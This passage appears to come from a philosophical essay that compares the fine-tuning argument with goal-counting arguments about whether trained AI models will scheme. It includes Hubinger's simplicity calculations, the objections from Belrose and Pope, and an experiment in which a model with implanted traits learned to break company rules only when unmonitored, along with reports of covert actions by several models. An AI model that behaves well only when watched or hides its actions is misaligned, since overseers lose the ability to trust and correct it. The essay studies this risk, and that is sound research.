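Infinitesimal probabilities don't solve this problem, because almost all of the probability still goes to goals that don't fit into the network. They do make the width of the target matter again. If α is the infinite number of goals on the list, ten aligned goals would get a probability of 10/α, and 10¹⁰⁰ aligned goals would get 10¹⁰⁰/α.

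### Halving the weight with every bit

Of these replies, advocates rely on unequal weights. Hubinger's computer that reads random bits gives short programs more weight, and Byrnes argued that counting goals and comparing their simplicity are two forms of the same argument. We can check this with a small numerical example of our own.

Suppose a string of random bits determines a model's goal. A five-bit header stands for "the goal is", and the next ten bits specify the goal. Only one of the 1,024 possible values of those ten bits gives an aligned goal.

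- *By counting*, each complete string has 15 bits and a probability of 1/32,768. There are 1,023 misaligned strings and one aligned string, so the odds are 1,023 to 1 against an aligned goal.
- *By simplicity*, a model that has the header and any goal at all needs only five particular bits, which has a probability of 1/32. The aligned goal needs all 15. The header alone is therefore 1,024 times as probable, and since one of its 1,024 completions is the aligned goal, the odds are again 1,023 to 1.

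So Byrnes is right that the two perspectives agree if drawing ten lucky bits is the only way to get an aligned goal. But a model that has learned from human writing already has some concept of helpfulness, and a short string might point to it. Suppose a separate string of seven bits does this. It has a probability of 1/128, or 256/32,768, which brings the aligned total to 257/32,768. The misaligned total is still 1,023/32,768, so the odds fall to about 4 to 1.

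| Length of the pointer to the aligned goal | Odds |
|---|---|
| No pointer | 1,023 to 1 against an aligned goal |
| 12 bits | 114 to 1 against |
| 7 bits | 4 to 1 against |
| 5 bits | about even |
| 3 bits | 4 to 1 in favour |

If the header has 20 free bits instead of ten, and still only one aligned completion, there are about a thousand times as many misaligned goals. The odds against an aligned goal also rise about a thousandfold without a pointer, but stay at about 4 to 1 with the 7-bit pointer. So the number of misaligned goals doesn't affect the odds, as in the earlier calculation with bits, only if there is a shortcut to the aligned goal.

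Hubinger's own calculation, in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, has this structure. He supposes that aligned and scheming models need the same bits to represent the world and to plan, and differ only in their objectives. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A schemer's objective takes *l* bits to make it long-term, plus *b* bits to specify which long-term objective it is. Any choice of the *b* bits gives a schemer, so scheming is favored if *l* is smaller than *a*, even if every complete scheming objective is longer than the aligned one. In his example, *a* is 7, *l* is 5 and *b* is 10. Hubinger thinks the real situation is probably worse, with the complete scheming objective shorter than the aligned one.

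The result is sensitive to Hubinger's assumptions. If the schemer needs three more bits than the aligned model for its extra reasoning, the odds in the example become 2 to 1 in favour of the aligned goal. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Hubinger had allowed only one objective that does well in training without being long-term, when there might be many, such as various things that correlate closely with reward. Some of these would not be exactly what the developers wanted, but a model pursuing them would not be scheming. With four 7-bit pointers to harmless goals instead of one, the odds of a schemer in the example are even. Hubinger agreed, and defended simple models of this kind as useful though probably wrong.

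#### Whose bits?

The lengths also depend on the machine that reads the strings. Hubinger grants that there is a question about which one to use, and suggests a machine whose bias among hypotheses generalizes about as well as neural networks do. A standard theorem slightly reduces the problem. If two machines can each run any program, switching between them changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. This is reassuring for ordinary predictions, because enough data will outweigh any fixed head start a machine gives one hypothesis.

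It is much less reassuring about schemers. A schemer and an aligned model do equally well in training, so training data never outweighs the head start a machine gives to either one. In the example, a difference of two bits decides which is more probable. An advocate could reply that the true difference is thousands of bits, in which case the choice between reasonable machines might not matter, but nobody has produced such an estimate for a real network.

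Hubinger thinks that a model trained only to predict text is unlikely to scheme, partly because prediction is a simple goal. One commenter replied that a naive reading of this argument, which judges simplicity by length, would make the chance of scheming depend on how simply the developers had collected the text. Training on every page that a Reddit post with more than three upvotes links to would make a schemer considerably less likely than training on the messy mixture that companies really use, which the commenter found very implausible. The commenter would instead judge a goal's simplicity in terms of the model's own picture of the world, where something close to reward could be as simple as prediction.

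Belrose and Pope object more generally to the word "simple". A short description makes a hypothesis probable if the language gives short descriptions to probable hypotheses. But then "simpler" only means "more probable", and our everyday sense of simplicity doesn't tell us which goals are simpler in that sense. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup raised a similar objection about distributions over constants.

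### Does weighting leave anything for counting to do?

A critic in the discussion asked what counting adds once the goals are weighted. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, which is no longer true of weighted goals.

One defender replied that we can count goals and weight them at the same time. That is true, but in the example the number of misaligned goals mattered only when there was no pointer. So counting matters if all goals are about equally hard for a network to acquire, which the critics doubt.

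But the defender's main claim was that misaligned goals outweigh aligned ones on every measure that seems reasonable. If that were true, we wouldn't need to know the right measure. Byrnes gives some support for this by considering the most extreme preference for simplicity, in which a model gets the simplest possible goal. That goal might be something like blackness, which would also be badly misaligned. A commenter on the May 2026 post about Bertrand's paradox said he would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that a goal drawn at random, with shorter descriptions weighted more heavily, would not be to fill the world with anime characters. To get that goal, he said, you would have to put a lot of specific information into the weighting.

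He would very probably win the bet, but anyone could make the same bet against any other specific goal. Developers are also trying to make models helpful, not to make them want anime characters, and training puts a lot of specific information into the network. The post's author called the appeal to almost all spaces "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objections. If we don't know how to weight goals, we also don't know how to weight the ways of weighting them.

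As in Koons's exchange with the McGrews, people also disagree about which measures are reasonable. Belrose and Pope think a measure based on how networks really learn would count against schemers, for two reasons. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Neither reason is decisive. Chatbots already react strongly to small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction. But a measure that reflects how networks learn is a reasonable one, so an advocate can't leave it off the list of reasonable measures.

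The claim about every reasonable measure also has to fit what we already know. The critic who asked about counting pointed out that language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. Before anyone tried this, an advocate could have said that almost all of the countless ways a model could treat French instructions were wrong on any reasonable measure. Either that would have been a mistake, or the reasonable measures include some on which the desired behaviour is common. The defender answers that desirable outcomes are rare by any account of networks he can construct. His answer concerns a harder target than following instructions, and he may be right about it, but he needs a calculation on a few specific measures.

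### Would rejecting the count rule out too much?

Barnes argued that if we may not assign probabilities to constants, we can't test any theory that has free constants. The May 2026 post drew a similar reply. One commenter said the post read like a fully general argument against probabilities and against reasoning about new situations, and that if so, it shouldn't have been about counting arguments in particular. The author answered that he was making a weaker claim: Bayesian reasoning doesn't tell us where to get our starting probabilities, and counting goals is not a particularly good source.

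Another commenter tried to show that the author must have a probability of doom whether he liked it or not. The commenter proposed a bet about a separate world whose fate doesn't affect you. You win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone there, and pay one cent if it does. Anyone would take the bet, which reveals that they don't think doom is practically certain. The author accepted that his willingness to bet implied something, but said he would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds. His answer seems reasonable, because taking the bet only shows that his probability of survival is above one in 100 billion. Nobody had doubted that, and a person can know it without counting any goals.

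Carlsmith makes the complaint more carefully, saying that Belrose and Pope haven't offered another account of how to reason when we know very little. Besides the murderer in a town of 1,000 people, he gives the example of waking up in one of a thousand white rooms. It seems reasonable to give room 734 a probability of about 1/1,000, although nobody designed the situation to be fair, as people do with dice. He would find their criticism more convincing if they could explain why this is sensible and still show that similar reasoning shouldn't lead to a substantial probability of scheming. Belrose replied that an essay on the principle of indifference might follow, because the principle also matters for the argument that we live in a computer simulation and for many popular arguments for the existence of God. The fine-tuning argument is an obvious candidate, though Belrose didn't name it.

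The rooms, like the town, are an easy case because a room is a natural unit. So a critic can accept a probability of 1/1,000 for room 734 and still reject equal weights for goals. Critics can also fairly point out a flaw without having a replacement. One told Hubinger that asking for an equally detailed rival model was a strange burden of proof. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest had similarly said that the defender of fine-tuning has to justify the probabilities.

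A defender of counting in the May 2026 discussion argued that the number of bad goals is some evidence, even if we should also look at the details. The defender compared it to a mole that is growing and has blurred edges, which may not be cancer but is more worrying than a mole without those features. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because doctors worry about such moles after seeing what became of many others. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup made this point about fish and dartboards. We have no such record for superintelligent systems.

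Barnes's reply succeeded in one respect, because some comparisons between theories do need a starting distribution. An example with invented figures shows how far this applies to goals. Suppose researchers set a trap that catches a schemer half the time and a model that isn't scheming 1% of the time, whatever their goals. If a model falls into it, the odds that it is scheming rise by a factor of 50. Carlsmith's starting probability of 25% rises to 94%, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% rises to about 5%. If a second, independent trap also catches the model, the probabilities rise to 99.9% and 71%. Both calculations need a starting probability for scheming, though the disagreement about it matters much less after two traps than after one. Neither needs a distribution over the goals a schemer might have, so someone who rejects the count of goals can test for scheming as well as anyone else.

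## Where does the parallel break down?

In the fine-tuning case, we know the outcome, a universe whose constants permit life, and try to infer the process behind it, whereas with AI goals we know the process, training, and try to predict an outcome we can't yet see.

### An urn and the hand that draws from it

Barnes disagrees with the philosopher Hans Halvorson about how much we can infer from a count when we don't know the process. In a 2014 preprint, Halvorson considered an urn holding 1 yellow ball and 99 purple ones, otherwise identical. He argued that we are equally likely to draw any of the balls, so our credence in drawing yellow should be 1%, whatever we learn about how the balls got into the urn. He thinks the laws of nature likewise fix the probability of life-permitting constants, and no deeper account of the universe's origin can change it. A life-permitting universe would then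 be as improbable with a designer as without one, so fine-tuning could not favour either hypothesis.

Barnes replies that the contents of an urn don't tell us how anybody picks a ball. Equal chances are a further assumption. Without it, he gives a probability of one half to a drawer who ignores colour, one quarter to a drawer who wants yellow and one quarter to a drawer who wants purple. If the urn is deep and dark with a narrow neck, wanting a colour makes no difference, and yellow still has a probability of 1%. If the urn is transparent, a drawer who wants a colour gets it, and the probability of yellow is

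½ × 0.01 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.255,

or about 25%.

The 25% depends on the assumptions behind it. Suppose the other 99 balls all have different colours, and a colour-seeking drawer is equally likely to want any of the 100 colours (the hundred colours are an addition to Barnes's example). The probability of yellow is then ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.01, or 1% again, although the urn still holds one yellow ball and 99 others. Barnes is still right that the count alone does not fix a probability. He makes the same point about a programmer who simulates a universe. The chosen laws may suggest a natural measure over starting states, but the programmer can pick a starting state in some other way.

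Nobody knows how the constants got their values, or whether any process set them. Hawthorne and Isaacs think we know enough physics to call some of the values surprising. They compare the near-perfect cancellation behind the cosmological constant to Bill and Melinda Gates spending billions of dollars a year and finding, ten years in a row, that the rise in Microsoft's share price has covered their spending to within a dollar. The comparison helps their case because we know that the couple's spending has almost nothing to do with the share price. We don't know whether the contributions to the cosmological constant are similarly independent.

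Training, by contrast, is a procedure that people designed, and they can record every step. SGD also favours some outcomes over others, because it changes a model according to how the model behaves.

But for goals the urn is not transparent. Suppose all 100 balls are yellow on the outside. One is yellow all the way through and stands for a model with the intended goal, while the other 99 have purple cores and stand for schemers. The drawer can't tell them apart. This brings back the 1% chance of drawing the solid yellow ball only if the drawer is equally likely to take any ball, and Barnes's objection applies to that assumption too. The solid ball might lie on top or be easier to grip. Nobody can yet work out the corresponding facts about a real network from the rule SGD follows.

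In the comments under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post about Bertrand's paradox, its author says that we don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

Belrose and Pope think that we can infer more from knowledge of the process. They say that nearly all AI systems learn to imitate some distribution of training data. If the data show behaviour that we would describe as pursuing a goal, a model that has learned the data well will behave as if it had a similar goal. They acknowledge that which of the many patterns in the data will have the most influence in situations unlike training remains an open question. This gap is important because a schemer would wait for such a situation.

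We know of no process that set the constants, whereas we know that training shapes an AI's goals but can't yet calculate or measure how. Researchers can work on that second problem.

### One universe, many training runs

In 1734 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made an argument about the planets that resembles the fine-tuning argument about the constants. The six planets then known move in nearly the same plane, with their orbits within 6°54′ of one another, or about a thirteenth of a right angle. He raised 1/13 to the fifth power, put the odds against such an arrangement at about 371,000 to 1, and rejected chance. He was right to reject it, but the orbits were never independent, because the planets formed together out of one rotating disc. Astronomers can also now compare the solar system with hundreds of others, whereas we have no other universes to compare with ours.

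Developers can train a model repeatedly and count the results. An experiment from October 2026 comes close to the situation that the goal-counting argument describes. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward training would make a model behave differently when nobody was watching, even though the reward did not favour this.

They started with Kimi K2.6, a language model whose parameters are public, and gave it four traits that they thought ordinary training could produce:

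- It wants to help as many people as possible over time, and values its own survival only as a means to that.
- It treats rules as means to an end.
- It acts on realistic probabilities and doesn't simply assume the worst.
- It knows how oversight works.

To instil the first three traits, they trained the model on 11,298 invented documents, none of which mentioned oversight. They then trained it on 718 example tasks, which reinforced these traits and added knowledge of oversight. None of the documents or tasks showed the model behaving differently when watched.

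Next they placed the model in three workplaces, each with a company rule that made it less helpful. As a sales agent, for example, it had to push the paid plan on every customer, although the free plan was always the right one. The model had a file showing whether anyone was monitoring the session. The table shows how often it followed the rule before reinforcement learning began.

| Workplace | The company's rule | Followed when monitored | Followed when not monitored |
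|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Recommend the paid plan to everyone | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Sensitive questions | Withhold the answer or pass the question to a weaker model | 19.4% | 1.4% |
| Programming | Leave the errors in free users' code unfixed | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers then rewarded the model for doing its task well and following the rule. Every training session was monitored, so a model that always followed the rule would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when watched. They repeated the training with four random seeds in each workplace. After at most 20 training steps, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance had grown from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. When the model complied under monitoring, its written reasoning included oversight as a reason in 92–100% of cases, up from 2–26%.

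The researchers also ran a control model that was trained about tools and oversight but not given the implanted traits. It received the same rewards, and in two of the three workplaces it did not learn to behave differently when watched. In the third it did to some extent, but mostly because it was following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the implanted traits, not training by reward alone, caused the effect.

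The same policies earned a high reward in both cases, yet one model learned to behave well only when watched and the other mostly didn't. The number of policies compatible with the reward was the same, so it can't explain the difference. An advocate of counting could reasonably reply that we should count only the networks near each starting point, but the count would then depend on what the model was like before the reward was applied.

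Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits that they thought would be enough for scheming, and worded the requests to bring out this kind of reasoning. The high percentages therefore measure how often models with these traits scheme. How common scheming is also depends on how often ordinary training produces the traits, which the experiment didn't measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of models with the traits scheme and no others do. If 1% of training runs produce the traits, 0.7% of runs produce a schemer. If 50% of runs produce the traits, 35% produce a schemer.

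The effect appeared in full in one other model, partly in a second, and not at all in the Nemotron family. The behaviour carried over from each workplace to the others, but not to a separate test of whether models scheme to preserve themselves. Hopman and colleagues found in 2026 that scheming in unmodified systems was rare and easily disrupted unless prompts were designed to provoke it.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found covert actions in six unmodified models from five companies. These included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Training against such actions greatly reduced them but did not eliminate them. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, but a model might hide something without having any goal beyond the task at hand.

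All six models date from 2025, and a count over such models may not carry over to more capable ones. In the October 2026 experiment, the model learned from a file whether anyone was watching. A more capable model might notice subtler signs, or suspect that the file was part of a test. Suppose that researchers train 300 models and catch no schemers. If their test catches every schemer, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs produce one. If it catches half, the limit is about 2%. If schemers recognize the test and always pass it, the 300 runs put no limit on the rate at all. (The 300 runs are an invented example.)

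Both kinds of evidence are therefore biased. We can observe only a universe that permits life, and less skilled schemers are easier to observe. But researchers can improve their tests for scheming and check them on models deliberately made into schemers, as in this experiment.

### When is a ratio enough?

The fine-tuning argument compares chance with design, whereas the goal-counting argument makes a forecast about which kind of model training will produce. For this we need only the weight of the schemers, *S*, and the weight of all the other models that get a high reward, *N*. If we know the weights only up to an unknown factor *c*, then the share of schemers is

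*cS* / (*cS* + *cN*) = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

and *c* drops out. Weights of 3 and 1 give 75%, and so do weights of 3 million and 1 million. The factor did not drop out when we compared chance with design, because the weights described only the chance hypothesis. A forecast compares two classes under one measure, while the fine-tuning argument compares one class under two hypotheses.

Hawthorne and Isaacs quote McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup as saying that "there is no way to establish ratios of regions in a non-normalizable space". This seems too strong for regions of finite size. The stretch from 1 to 2 is half as long as the stretch from 2 to 4, even on an infinite line. If we learned that a constant lay in one of these two stretches, we could spread probability evenly over both, and the shorter would get one third. Pruss relies on a ratio of this kind when he compares a blast near the Earth with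 one in the Andromeda Galaxy.

The ratio is less helpful when a class is infinite. The table sets out the possibilities for goals, as worked out here.

| Weight of schemers | Weight of other models | Share of schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | *S* / (*S* + *N*) |
| Infinite | Finite | 100%, however many other models there are |
| Infinite | Infinite | Undefined, unless we choose an order in which to count |

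Only in the first row does the size of the target matter. Real networks belong there, since they have finitely many parameter settings.

We can also compare hypotheses that both give an outcome a probability of zero. Hawthorne and Isaacs imagine an amateur who hits a random point on a dartboard and an expert who hits a random point in the bullseye. Each has probability zero of hitting any particular point, but the expert is more likely to hit a small region around a point in the bullseye, however small the region. If the bullseye covers a hundredth of the board (a figure added here for illustration), the expert is 100 times as likely to hit any such region. This works because the board is finite. As we made the board larger, the ratio would grow without limit, and on an infinite board the amateur would have no probability distribution. So the method doesn't work for a chance hypothesis with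 equal weights over an infinite range.

Even a ratio between finite classes depends on what gets equal weight. If we spread weight evenly over *K*, the stretch from 2 to 4 again gets twice as much as the stretch from 1 to 2. If we spread it evenly over the logarithm of *K*, they get the same amount, and if we spread it evenly over 1/*K*, the stretch from 1 to 2 gets twice as much. So goal counting still has the problem of choosing a measure. A participant in the discussion pointed out to Hubinger that the comparison also has to include harmless models whose goals are slightly wrong.

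### Two parodies

Critics parody both arguments. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup's coarse-tuning argument assigns an enormous life-permitting range a probability of zero, the same as a narrow one. Belrose and Pope use the goal-counting argument's reasoning to predict that neural networks will overfit.

Anyone faced with a parody argument can accept its conclusion or find a difference between it and the original. Pruss accepts the conclusion and says that coarse-tuning is good evidence for a designer. Most people find this hard to believe, but no observation contradicts him, because nobody can check how often universes with wide life-permitting ranges have designers.

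Advocates of goal counting can't do the same, because researchers have repeatedly found that networks that do well in training usually do well on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance very well across a wide variety of tasks and network designs, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data. An advocate therefore has to find a difference, as Hubinger did when he said that we should count programs, not functions.

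The overfitting parody has a more clearly false conclusion than the coarse-tuning argument, but it is less closely connected to its original. The coarse-tuning argument uses the same constant, equal weights and limit as the fine-tuning argument, and changes only the width of the range. The overfitting parody counts functions, whereas the argument it parodies is about goals.

Belrose and Pope also parody the claim that SGD will favour schemers because their goals can be simple. By the same reasoning, SGD should prefer an overfitting network to one that generalizes, because the overfitting network can do something very simple on new data, such as always giving the same answer. They think this argument is, at first sight, about as plausible as the original.

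I don't think this parody works. A network that adds correctly on the 992 training problems from the addition experiment and answers 0 to everything else has to encode which problems are the training problems. Specifying 992 random problems out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. A network that simply adds needs no such list, so the overfitting network is more complicated. A schemer may not need a list either, since it could use its general understanding of the world to tell whether it was in training.

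The measured results also leave open the kind of generalization that matters most for scheming. A network that learns addition from some problems and then solves others has generalized to new cases of the same kind. In the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, which used implanted traits, good behaviour mostly didn't carry over from monitored sessions to unmonitored ones. So we can't infer from the success of deep learning what a model that knows it is being watched will do when it isn't.

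### If the objection succeeds

Suppose the normalizability objection, or the related complaint about choosing a measure, defeats both arguments. Colyvan and colleagues conclude that even if the universe is fine-tuned, it doesn't follow that it is improbable, and so the fine-tuning requires no explanation, theistic or otherwise. The first part is right if the objection is sound. The second goes a little further than the objection supports, because failing to show that something is improbable doesn't show that it was to be expected. A physicist could still reasonably look for a theory that fixes the constants, but the fine-tuning would give us no reason to change the probability we assign to a designer.

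If the counting argument fails, the odds on scheming also stay where they were before anyone counted goals, and there is much less agreement about what those odds were. Someone who believed in a 25% chance of scheming only because of the count would lose their reason for that estimate, but wouldn't gain a reason to believe in 0.1%. Belrose and Pope reach 0.1% partly by arguing that once we reject the principle of indifference, there is very little reason left to worry. This assumes that scheming needs a special argument before it deserves any weight. Their claims about how networks learn could support a low estimate, but those claims need evidence beyond the failure of the counting argument.

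We shouldn't assume even odds either. In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the author says that deep ignorance about how a system gets its goals doesn't justify a probability of 50%, and is sceptical of anyone, optimist or pessimist, who predicts those goals with certainty. In the October 2026 experiment, a model with four fairly ordinary-sounding traits learned to break the rules when nobody was watching. A low estimate of the risk has to rest on evidence that normal training seldom produces such traits, or that developers would notice if it did.
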